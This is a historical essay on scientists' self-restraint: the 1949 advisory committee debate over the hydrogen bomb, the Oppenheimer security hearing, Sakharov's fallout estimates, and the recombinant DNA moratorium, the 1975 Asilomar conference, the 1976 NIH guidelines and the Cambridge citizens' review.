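|---|---|---|
| Signers | Conant, Rowe, Smith, DuBridge, Buckley, Oppenheimer | Fermi, Rabi |
| Promise | Never produce the bomb, whatever the Soviet Union does | Declare the bomb wrong and invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it |
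| Moral objection | It "might become a weapon of genocide" | It is "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" |
| If the Soviet Union builds one | The existing stock of atomic bombs would allow comparable reprisals | A test would probably be detectable, and atomic bombs allow adequate retaliation |

Fermi and Rabi used harsher language but made a weaker commitment, since their pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb depended on the Soviet Union joining it. Galison and Bernstein (1989) object in *In Any Light* that this condition implies America would need the bomb if the Soviet Union built one. They add that nobody on the committee explained why. The omission matters because both annexes describe atomic bombs as a sufficient answer to a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi may have seen the condition as a diplomatic offer. Asking the Soviet Union to join the pledge would have tested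 its intentions at little risk, since it could hardly develop the weapon without a test.

The commissioners told President Truman that they could not settle the question themselves, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. On January 31, 1950, he announced that the United States would try to build the hydrogen bomb. He told the advisory committee not to discuss its reasons. According to *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer offered to resign as the committee's chairman, but the head of the commission refused. Oppenheimer continued to advise the program he had opposed.

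### Moral, strategic or technical?

The committee gave moral, strategic and technical reasons, and its members' records make it hard to tell which mattered most. Galison and Bernstein show that few of the leading scientists were consistent. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on the Super during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, and supported it again by 1947. On October 21, 1949, nine days before he signed the majority annex, Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". He doubted that "the miserable thing" would work or could be delivered by anything faster than an ox cart, but mostly he feared that the country would come to rely on it.

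Conant seems to have changed Oppenheimer's mind. Conant had told him that the bomb would be built "over my dead body", and he opposed it at the meeting on moral grounds. Oliver Buckley, the head of Bell Laboratories, saw no moral difference between one bomb and another several times larger, but Conant replied that there were grades of morality. Conant also had a strategic motive, since he wanted the United States to build up its armies in Europe and feared that a bigger bomb would look like a substitute. Fermi and Rabi both favored going ahead on Saturday but had changed their minds by Sunday.

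The technical objections were stronger than the committee knew. Bethe (1982) explains in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, a history he wrote in 1954, that the design debated in 1949 was a failure. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleague Cornelius Everett, working without a fast computer, checked calculations that Teller's group had made in 1946 and found them wrong. The bomb would need an extraordinary amount of tritium, a form of hydrogen that is very hard to make. Ulam and Fermi then found more problems, and by January 1951 Teller still had no solution. That spring he and Ulam came up with an entirely different design. The advisory committee accepted it at once, and the United States tested it successfully on November 1, 1952.

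Oppenheimer later testified that the committee would never have opposed the bomb if the 1951 design had been proposed in 1949. The committee had never claimed that the bomb was impossible, though his testimony, taken alone, makes its objection look technical. The moral case in the annexes should have been stronger by 1951, because a bomb that is sure to work kills at least as many civilians as one that might not. Circumstances had also changed along with the design. Truman had made his decision, the United States was at war in Korea, and Soviet scientists might find whatever the Americans had found.

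The advisers' moral objection was probably sincere but dependent on a strategic judgment. They thought America could safely do without the hydrogen bomb because it had plenty of atomic ones. It was also easier to refuse a weapon that might not work. Oppenheimer came close to admitting this in 1954. He said the 1949 program made so little technical sense that people could also argue against wanting the bomb at all, but the 1951 program was "technically so sweet" that they could not.

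Some of the strategic thinking was wrong. Over lunch during the October meeting, Oppenheimer told Alvarez that the Soviets would not build the bomb if the United States didn't. The Soviet program had already recruited Sakharov, who wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or weakness. But the majority had allowed for a Soviet bomb, and its advice depended more on whether atomic bombs would be enough to deter its use. Bethe thought they would have been. York, a physicist who had run a weapons laboratory, also found the committee's advice basically correct in his later review, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. Nobody can check whether they were right, because the United States never had to face a Soviet hydrogen bomb without one of its own.

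Supporters of the bomb also made a strategic mistake in fearing that Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, had given away the secret of the Super. According to a 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he could have passed on only the mistaken assumptions of Teller's wartime group.

### Bethe changes course

Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. In October 1949, Teller asked him to come back and work on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe discussed it with the physicists Victor Weisskopf and George Placzek and decided that even if hydrogen bombs won a war, the world left afterward would not be worth preserving.

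On February 4, 1950, four days after Truman's announcement, Bethe and eleven other physicists asked the United States to pledge never to use the hydrogen bomb first. In his article that April, Bethe argued that America's quarrel with the Soviet Union was mainly about methods, such as labor camps and the suppression of free speech, so America would ruin its own case by resorting to mass slaughter. He saw only one valid reason to build the bomb, which was to deter the Soviets from using theirs, but he thought atomic bombs would be enough to "even the score".

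Bethe started working on the hydrogen bomb that summer. He said in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that he mainly hoped to prove the bomb was impossible, which would have protected both countries. The 1951 discovery ended that hope, and he then felt that the United States should have the bomb "first and as soon as possible". He was at Los Alamos in early 1952, when the designers ran into major difficulties and solved them.

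Bethe had an unusual but coherent reason to join the hydrogen bomb project. He hoped to prove that fusion weapons could not work, which would have meant that the Soviet Union could not build them either. But he could not work only toward that result, because finding out why one design fails also helps colleagues look for one that works. His later position that it was important for America to build the bomb first is harder to reconcile with his article. If atomic bombs were enough to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb, getting there first was not so important.

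Bethe's help was valuable because few senior scientists would join the hydrogen bomb project. In a memoir excerpt in the National Security Archive's *Hydrogen Bomb Physicist's Book Runs Afoul of Energy Department*, the physicist Kenneth Ford could think of only three who joined full-time, including Teller. Ford listed Bethe as one of three "brilliant consultants", along with Fermi, who had called the bomb evil in any light.

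### The case against Oppenheimer

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Its letter of charges covered his past ties to communists and his conduct on the hydrogen bomb, including claims that he had continued to oppose the project after Truman approved it and had discouraged other scientists from joining. He asked for a hearing, and a three-member board chaired by Gordon Gray, a former secretary of the Army, heard about forty witnesses in April and May 1954.

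Teller testified that he did not think Oppenheimer was disloyal, but that he would feel safer if "public matters would rest in other hands". Many scientists at Los Alamos later shunned Teller for this. Bethe told the board that offering unpopular advice after deeper thought was an expression of "particular loyalty". The Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name* reports that Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as the laboratory's director, said Oppenheimer had not hindered the program, though he had not recruited for it either.

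The board concluded that Oppenheimer was loyal and kept secrets well, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. TIME's *THE ATOM* quotes the board's finding that the hydrogen bomb project would have moved faster with his enthusiastic support, and that "whatever the motivation", his opposition had affected the country's security. By that standard, an adviser could become a security risk by giving honest advice through the proper channels, because others found it persuasive.

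The board's claim about delay is also doubtful. Truman overruled the committee three months after it reported, and until the spring of 1951 nobody had a workable design to speed up. Bethe argued that more people would have made no difference before then, and that the project also had to wait for better atomic bombs and faster computers. He was hardly neutral, since he had opposed the bomb and was Oppenheimer's friend, but the dates support him. Oppenheimer's attitude may have kept some able people away, and one of them might have found the new design sooner.

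On June 29 the commissioners voted four to one against Oppenheimer, a day before his contract as a consultant was due to expire. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) based its decision on his communist associations and on "fundamental defects" in his character. The most serious example was a false story he had told a security officer in 1943 about a Soviet attempt to get information from him, which he now admitted was a "tissue of lies". The commission said that it attached no importance to his opinions on the hydrogen bomb.

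The 1949 debate still figured in the board's decision. Oppenheimer had told the board that his committee was "surprisingly unanimous" and that nobody had been able to ask Seaborg, who was in Sweden, for his opinion. But two weeks before the committee met, Seaborg had written to him that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the hydrogen bomb, yet could not conclude that the country should not make one. Oppenheimer should have mentioned this letter in the committee's report, but did not, though one reluctant vote would not have changed the result.

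Commissioner Thomas Murray went further than his colleagues and called Oppenheimer disloyal. Henry Smyth, the only physicist on the commission, dissented. He considered the hydrogen bomb charges the most important in the original letter and was confident that Oppenheimer would keep the secrets he knew. On December 16, 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, because the commission had used a flawed process and broken its own rules.

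### Sakharov's warning from inside the Soviet program

Sakharov contributed key ideas to the Soviet hydrogen bomb and became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences at 32. In June 1958 he published *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, an estimate of how many people nuclear tests would harm. The paper concentrated on carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. Every nuclear explosion in the air makes some, including those of the "clean" bombs that Teller was promoting in America. Half of it takes more than five thousand years to decay, and people absorb it along with ordinary carbon.

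He calculated that a one-megaton explosion, equal to a million tons of TNT, would eventually give each person a dose of 0.00075 roentgens, a tiny amount. But he assumed that there is no safe dose, so that a small risk to billions of people adds up to a definite number of victims. With a future population of 30 billion and three serious illnesses or deaths for every 10,000 people exposed to one roentgen, the number of victims per megaton is

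0.00075 × 30,000,000,000 × 0.0003 ≈ 6,750

Sakharov estimated that radioactive carbon from nuclear explosions would claim 6,600 victims per megaton, spread over some 8,000 years. Including the other radioactive products raised his estimate to about 10,000 per megaton. He put the total yield of the tests already conducted at 50 megatons, which meant 500,000 victims.

Defenders of nuclear testing pointed out that people get larger doses of radiation from cosmic rays than from the tests. Sakharov answered that the two world wars had added less than 10% to the century's death rate, and this did not make war normal. He was most troubled that nobody could be punished, because nobody could prove that radiation from a test had caused any particular death, and that future generations could not defend themselves against his generation's decisions.

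Sakharov's estimate has held up well, partly because his errors canceled out. Von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, notes that the United Nations assumes a future population of 10 billion, not the 30 billion Sakharov assumed, but that the cancer risk per unit of radiation now looks higher than he thought. Sakharov also undercounted the tests, which had reached about 95 megatons by the end of 1957. By 1980, when atmospheric testing ended, the total was 440 megatons. For all of these tests, Sakharov's method gives about 3 million victims of carbon-14, and von Hippel's newer figures give between 1.3 and 5.2 million. Both calculations assume that no dose of radiation is safe, and neither can ever be confirmed statistically, because far more people get the same diseases from other causes.

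Sakharov also told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that some of the large tests his government was planning were unnecessary. Khrushchev replied that scientists should design the weapons and leave their use to political leaders. By Sakharov's account, Khrushchev said he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Teller had also told Szilard in 1945 that scientists should not decide how weapons were used, though he wanted the public to decide. Sakharov kept working and helped design the largest bomb ever exploded, a 50-megaton weapon that the Soviet Union tested in October 1961. He estimated that it would eventually claim another half a million victims.

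Sakharov had more success with the test ban treaty. Negotiators were stuck on how many inspections to allow, because underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. He urged his government to accept a ban on all tests except underground ones, where the inspections were needed. The United States had suggested something similar in 1959, but this time the Soviet leaders agreed. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the treaty in 1963. Worldwide protests against fallout and fear after the Cuban missile crisis had also pushed them toward it.

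In 1968 Sakharov wrote an essay on the danger of nuclear war and the need for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West. It circulated in typed copies, and *The New York Times* printed it that July. The authorities then removed him from secret work. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975 for his campaigns for human rights and disarmament, and was in internal exile in Gorky from 1980 to 1986.

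### What the costs bought

Rotblat's resignation would have been strong evidence of his sincerity, but he was not allowed to give his reason for it. The story about his wife hid that reason, so his departure warned nobody about the bomb, and it did not slow the project. He moved into medical physics and later helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. His 1944 resignation probably made him more credible in his disarmament work, but by then the countries he hoped to persuade had thousands of bombs.

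Oppenheimer did not choose his punishment, so it is weaker evidence of what he believed in 1949. He had some warning, since his secretary read the committee's report and predicted that it would get him into a lot of trouble. As chairman he could put his objections directly to the people in charge, which Szilard never managed to do in 1945, but he still lost the argument. The hearing made him a martyr in the eyes of many scientists, but it ended his influence inside the government and showed other advisers that they could be punished for unwelcome advice.

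Bethe gave up very little. He kept his clearance, and having worked on the bomb, he could challenge the claim that it had been delayed with technical authority. In 1958 he led a government panel on detecting secret tests, which helped prepare for the test ban. But he had helped build a weapon he had called morally indefensible, and a skeptic could fairly ask how seriously he had meant it.

Sakharov influenced policy most clearly while he was still a trusted weapon designer, though he gained most of his moral authority after he lost that position. His access did not guarantee influence. Khrushchev ignored him when he wanted fewer tests, but listened when he offered a way to reach a treaty that Khrushchev had his own reasons to sign.

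## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the Asilomar conference, 1971 to 1976

In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had worked out how dangerous they were. The experiments used recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. The eleven feared that it could turn harmless bacteria into germs that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics, though they could cite no accident. Their leader was Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), he looked for a precedent and studied Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt. Einstein, however, had wanted atomic research to go faster. The biologists kept to this temporary halt, or moratorium, until February 1975, when they replaced it with safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, on the California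 coast.

### The SV40 experiment

Researchers first isolated SV40, a monkey virus, in 1960 and soon found that it caused tumors in hamsters. It had also contaminated some batches of polio vaccine, which manufacturers grew in monkey kidney cells. Some viruses move genes from one bacterium to another, and Berg thought he might use SV40 to carry a foreign gene into an animal cell, where he could study how the gene worked.

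*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes two parts of the project. David Jackson, a postdoctoral researcher, was joining the virus SV40 to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, to see whether bacterial genes would work in animal cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student, planned to put the same hybrid into *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that most genetics laboratories used, so that the bacteria would make many copies of the virus's genes. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg did not plan to put his hybrids into bacteria. That may be true of Jackson's part of the project, but Mertz was preparing to do this.

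In June 1971 Mertz took a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York and told the class about her plan. The instructor, a 31-year-old microbiologist named Robert Pollack, was appalled. *E. coli* lives in people's intestines, so a bacterium carrying tumor-virus genes might escape and spread them. Pollack telephoned Berg on June 28. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), a history by a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), quotes Pollack describing the situation as a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

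Pollack's fear could come true only if the bacterium escaped the laboratory and survived in somebody's gut, the viral genes worked there or moved into other cells, and those genes caused cancer in people. Nobody had shown that SV40 caused cancer in people, although it could make human cells in a dish behave like tumor cells. Most biologists believed that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could no longer live outside the laboratory. But K-12 could exchange genes with other bacteria, and microbiologists worried that it would meet the strains that do live in people (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Many of the gene splicers had trained as biochemists and had little experience handling germs.

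Mertz already had doubts about the eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation, which the biologist Ethan Signer had discussed in a class she took as a student at MIT. She had gone ahead partly because putting DNA into a bacterium seemed a long way from altering people. Pollack raised a danger she had not seriously considered, and she told Berg that she would not continue. She did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people".

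Berg was indignant at first and saw no real danger. He then consulted other scientists, including virologists at NIH who worked in a building dedicated to colleagues killed by laboratory infections. By the end of 1971 he had decided to hold back because he could not be certain that his staff were safe. By then Jackson had joined SV40 to the plasmid in a test tube, but nobody in the laboratory put the hybrid DNA into bacteria or animal cells. Mertz made a similar hybrid by a much easier method in 1972. She told a questioner at a meeting that she had sterilized it in an autoclave instead of trying it in *E. coli*.

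In January 1973 Berg and Pollack gathered about 100 scientists at Asilomar for a first, less famous conference, on the hazards of tumor viruses. The attendees found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people. Berg also had his own staff tested for antibodies to SV40, and Yi reports that all of them had been exposed. Some may have been exposed through polio vaccine, but the result gave little reason to think that his laboratory was containing the virus.

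### A method that anyone could use

Jackson had needed a series of unreliable enzymes to join two pieces of DNA. Mertz's shortcut relied on a single cutting enzyme, EcoRI, which came from Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. EcoRI recognizes a sequence of six DNA letters and cuts the two strands at slightly different points, leaving a short single strand at each end. These ends match whatever organism the DNA came from, so they stick together. Because DNA has four letters, a given run of six turns up by chance about once in 4⁶, or 4,096, positions, so almost any organism's DNA has many places for EcoRI to cut.

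Mertz and her colleague Ronald Davis published the shortcut in November 1972. That month Boyer and Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist who studied antibiotic resistance, agreed at a meeting in Hawaii to use EcoRI on Cohen's plasmids. Their method had four steps:

1. Cut a plasmid and the DNA to be copied with EcoRI.
2. Mix the pieces so that their ends pair up, and seal the joints with a second enzyme.
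3. Put the new plasmids into *E. coli*.
4. Grow the bacteria on an antibiotic that the plasmid helps them resist. Only those that took up a plasmid survive, and each grows into a colony that carries identical copies, or clones, of the DNA.

Cohen and Boyer had their method for combining DNA working by March 1973. Cohen wanted to say nothing until they published, but Boyer described the results in June at a conference in New Hampshire, where somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two younger researchers asked the conference chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, the scientists still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and the Academy turned to Berg.

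Another of Berg's students, John Morrow, saw an opportunity in Boyer's results and joined Boyer and Cohen without telling Berg. By October they had put frog DNA into *E. coli*, which copied it. Morrow had watched Mertz give up her project, and he chose a frog gene that seemed unlikely to worry anyone. But the experiment showed that bacteria could copy animal genes, and Berg began getting calls from scientists who wanted materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment". When he asked, he found that they had not considered the dangers. He said the new method "made it possible for anybody to do anything". In 1971, so few laboratories could attempt such work that Pollack had needed to make only one telephone call.

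### The letter of July 1974

On April 17, 1974, Berg met six colleagues at MIT to plan a study for the Academy. As Berg remembered it, Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University said that if they had any guts, they would tell people not to do these experiments. They drafted a letter telling people not to do them. Berg and Zinder signed it with David Baltimore, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, Sherman Weissman, Davis and David Hogness. Boyer and Cohen, who had invented the method, also signed, as did James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. Mertz and Pollack did not sign. The group released the letter at a press conference on July 18, and *Science* and *Nature* published it.

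| Experiment | What the signers asked |
|---|---|
| Building plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains lacked | Defer |
| Joining DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA | Defer |
| Joining animal DNA to plasmids or bacterial viruses | Weigh carefully |
| Other recombinant DNA work, such as moving harmless genes between bacteria | No request |

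This covered only some recombinant DNA research, although people often describe it as a complete halt. Mertz's experiment fell under the second request. Morrow's fell under the third, which advised caution because animal DNA might contain hidden tumor-virus genes, but still allowed laboratories to clone frog genes. The signers also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international conference early in 1975.

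Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, and the National Library of Medicine both say that scientists universally observed the moratorium. Nobody was policing it, so this can only mean no violation came to light. There is good evidence that some scientists changed their research. Baltimore set aside polio studies that would have used the new technique. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped experiments he was already running and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits.

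Other scientists resented the request. The version in *Nature* dropped a word, which made it seem to ban the long-running research of Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal bacteria. He wrote to the journal that he wished the Americans had put it "less pompously". Some Europeans suspected a trick. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, quote the Zürich biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague say that the Americans were creating a "closed shop": they had their first results and would keep exploring them while the moratorium held everybody else back. Cohen and Boyer did have a head start, but both they and the Europeans could continue the work that the letter allowed, and the Americans had also given up the deferred experiments.

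### The conference of February 1975

Berg drew up the guest list. About 150 scientists came, some 90 of them American and five from the Soviet Union. Sixteen journalists also attended, after promising to file nothing until the conference ended. Most of the guests were molecular biologists, and the French participant Philippe Kourilsky later regretted the absence of ecologists. The organizers considered inviting Signer, Mertz's old teacher, who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research, but they decided against it. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants received copies but did not formally discuss it.

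Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of gene splicing. Berg later argued that such possibilities were still far off, whereas the scientists had to decide at once whether their next experiments were safe. The narrow agenda also made agreement easier, since people who disagreed about eugenics could still agree on laboratory precautions such as air filters. It kept the scientists close to the subject they knew best, though even there their knowledge had gaps. After one panel presented a long list of rules for plasmid experiments, Anderson asked which of its members had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience.

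Watson then called for an end to the moratorium without adopting the panel's categories of restriction. Singer asked him what had changed in the six months since he signed the letter. Watson complained that nobody could measure the risks. This was a reasonable objection to sorting experiments into fine grades of danger, but it was no reason to think them safe, and the same ignorance had led him to sign. Watson also had an interest in the outcome, because he directed Cold Spring Harbor, where researchers worked on tumor viruses. Two years earlier, at the first Asilomar conference, a Yale scientist had suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for controlling cancer, and Watson had objected that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research.

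Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, wanted more caution than the other members of the panel on animal viruses, who thought existing rules for tumor viruses would do for most experiments. In a minority report that only he signed, Lewis wrote that nobody should put animal-virus genes into new combinations until safer carriers were available. A day later, the panel accepted the need for biological as well as physical barriers in a revised report that every member signed.

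On the third evening the lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told the scientists they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio" of their experiments, because that was a decision for society. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained how they could owe damages through negligence, claims by injured laboratory workers, or strict liability, which can apply even to people who were careful. He suggested in passing that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their research. Berg recalled that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience", and Fredrickson believes that the scientists became more determined to show that they could finish what they had started.

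According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, Berg warned the participants that other people might impose standards on them if their recommendations looked self-serving, so they had to "start high and work down". Strict rules both protected the public and left the scientists in charge. It is hard to tell from the rules alone which purpose mattered more to the people who voted for them.

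Berg and the other organizers spent that night writing a statement and gave everyone a copy in the morning. Berg hoped to avoid formal votes, but Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist and fellow organizer, proposed one on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone voted for it. They argued over details until lunch, when Berg asked for a vote on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. One participant counted about four hands against. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, names Cohen, Watson and the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg, while Fredrickson adds Kourilsky and Waclaw Szybalski of Wisconsin. The vote somewhat exaggerates the agreement, because people were approving a text that the organizers still had to revise.

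### Matching containment to risk

Containment means the physical or biological barriers that keep a dangerous agent inside the laboratory. The final version of *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that the effectiveness of containment "should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". Brenner had already suggested graded categories of risk to a British government inquiry, and the statement used four such categories.

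| Risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth; limited access; safety cabinets for work that creates a mist | Cloning frog DNA in bacteria |
| Moderate | Gloves; filters; air pressure kept low so that air flows in; weakened bacteria | Cloning monkey DNA or tumor-virus genes in bacteria |
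| High | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of air and waste; thoroughly tested weakened bacteria | Making a highly virulent human germ resistant to a useful antibiotic |

Under this scheme, a biologist repeating Morrow's frog experiment needed little more than careful lab practice and a safety cabinet, while someone giving a dangerous germ a new resistance might need a sealed suite of rooms. The statement also classed some experiments as too dangerous for any existing laboratory, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten liters of bacteria that could make harmful products.

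Mertz's SV40 experiment belonged at the moderate level rather than on that list, so a scientist could do it once suitably weakened bacteria existed. The organizers had no new evidence that the experiment was safe, but they replaced the ban with this condition because weakened bacteria would make an escape less likely to cause harm.

Brenner had pressed this idea, biological containment, on the second day. Air filters and gloves depend on people using them properly, but scientists can choose bacteria that die if they escape. One way is to breed a strain that needs a nutrient available only in the laboratory. Scientists can also weaken the plasmid or virus that carries the foreign gene, so that it grows only in that strain and can't move to a healthier one. A group of specialists in bacterial viruses worried that the plasmid panel had overemphasized weakened plasmids. They worked late that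 night, and by morning they had a design on paper for a virus that might be a safer carrier.

The scheme's weakness was that it relied on estimated risks. Berg and colleagues admitted that judging the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and expected to move experiments up or down the scale as they learned more. For example, they ranked DNA from mammals as riskier than DNA from frogs, based on a sensible but untested guess that mammalian DNA was more likely to contain hidden viruses that infect people.

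### The federal guidelines of June 1976

The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Singer recounts that the committee then worked for about a year and a half on permanent rules. Fredrickson, by then NIH director, issued them on June 23, 1976. NIH (1976) announced that they applied at once to its own laboratories and to those of its grantees and contractors. NIH funded most of the research in the field and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules, but private companies did not have to comply.

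According to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, the NIH rules were stricter than those scientists had recommended at Asilomar. The guidelines gave every permitted experiment two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the bacteria. The physical levels ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, with air locks and showers. The biological levels ran from EK1, the standard K-12 strain, to EK3, a weakened strain that scientists had also tested by feeding it to animals.

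At the middle level, EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. That sounds like almost none, but bacteria are numerous. A dense culture has roughly a billion in each milliliter, so a spill of one milliliter would leave

1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 10 survivors

A spill of ten liters would leave about 100,000 surviving bacteria. This helps explain why the Asilomar organizers had treated large cultures as a separate danger, and why the guidelines relied on secure laboratories as well as weakened bacteria. They used both barriers because the chances of getting past each one multiply. If a P3 laboratory let out only one bacterium in a million (an invented figure), and its failures were independent of the strain's, an average of 0.1 survivors would escape from a ten-liter spill.

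### What the biologists gave up

The moratorium lasted just over seven months, from the letter to the final vote. For the signers it lasted closer to ten, if they stopped their experiments when they drafted the letter. This was a long time in a field where laboratories were making the same discoveries within weeks of one another. Afterward, anyone who wanted to do riskier experiments had to find or build a special laboratory, and few existed.

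The signers had asked everyone to stop, so they did not have to watch a competitor do the experiments they had deferred. In 1949 Fermi and Rabi had wanted a pledge against the hydrogen bomb that other countries would join, but they never got one. The biologists had an easier task because their rivals were colleagues who read the same journals and often depended on the same funders, rather than a hostile government working in secret. A scientist who joined the moratorium lost time but did not fall behind his competitors, so joining is weaker evidence of his sincerity than stopping alone would have been. Some signers also had commercial prospects. In November 1974, with the moratorium still in force, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method.

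Berg had stopped alone in 1971, and he lost more by it. While his group stayed away from cloning SV40, Cohen, Boyer and Berg's student Morrow became the first to clone genes, and Yi describes Berg as quite upset. Mertz probably gave up the most. By June 1972 she had made a hybrid and only had to put it into bacteria, which could have made her the first person to clone a gene. She switched her dissertation to other work on SV40, and after her doctorate she moved to England to study tumor viruses by other methods.

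## How the Asilomar organizers were judged

Some critics of Berg and his fellow organizers thought that gene splicers should not write their own safety rules. Others, including one signer of the 1974 letter, thought the danger was imaginary. The dispute spread from scientific journals to the city hall of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and then to Congress, and historians were still arguing about it in 2026.

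### Self-policing or false alarm

Time did not name the critic who said "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". Historians usually credit the line to Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose work on how the units of DNA pair up helped Watson and Francis Crick find its structure. Chargaff knew the science well but did not splice genes himself.

David Hogness, who had signed the 1974 letter, ran the NIH subcommittee that was drafting the guidelines. He was also cutting up fruit-fly DNA and putting the pieces into bacteria to find out what they did. Critics feared these "shotgun" experiments because nobody knew in advance what most of the pieces were. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist in Science for the People, compared Hogness's role to "having the chairman of General Motors write the specifications for safety belts". The comparison is a little unfair, since gene splicers would have been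 among the first people infected by their own mistakes. But unlike their neighbors, they also stood to gain discoveries. Even Roy Curtiss, who had stopped his own experiments in 1974, told NIH that people might think the researchers had a vested interest in the rules, and urged it to consult a wider group.

Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, held hearings two months after the conference. He gave the scientists credit for thinking about the consequences of their work, but objected that they alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, so they were making public policy in private. After the guidelines came out, Kennedy told NIH he was pleased that it had involved "knowledgeable people from outside the medical research and scientific communities". He now wanted the rules to cover all research, including work NIH did not fund.

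Watson, by contrast, complained that scientists had overreacted. According to Distillations, he called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" that should make scientists ashamed, and thought himself a "jackass" for signing the letter. In 1977 he wrote that the affair was "hopelessly overblown" and compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, worried that the debate would disturb the public for no reason and lead to restrictions on all research.

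Someone could believe both charges, because a group can exaggerate a danger and still keep too much control over the response. In Cambridge, people with no stake in the research examined both the danger and the response.

### The Cambridge hearings and the citizens' board

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory at the P3 level, the second strictest in the NIH scheme. After a local weekly newspaper ran an exposé, Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, opposed the laboratory. He suggested that the scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster.

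The city council held its first hearing on June 23, the day NIH issued its guidelines. Residents packed the room, and the hearing ran until 1 a.m. Maxine Singer testified for NIH alongside scientists from Harvard and MIT, but their explanations confused the officials. Vellucci told the crowd that wherever the research took place, "all of us stand to be affected by the outcome". This was a good reason to listen to the residents but a weaker one for a local ban, since a dangerous germ could also reach Cambridge from somewhere else.

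Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that at a second hearing, on July 7, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" halt to research at the P3 and P4 levels. It also voted to set up a review board. Some people wanted the board to include supporters and opponents of the research along with neutral citizens. The city manager told the council in August that he had rejected this idea because he thought it would create antagonism (City of Cambridge, 1976). He chose residents instead, including an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a nun, an engineer, an ethicist and a community activist. Daniel Hayes, a former mayor, became chairman.

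In the same letter, the Cambridge city manager asked the board to consider whether P3 research "may have any adverse effect on public health within the City". The question was about as narrow as the agenda at Asilomar, and it left out eugenics, weapons and profit. The members met for months, visited laboratories at Harvard and MIT and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. They also staged a debate between two Nobel laureates, Baltimore and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research.

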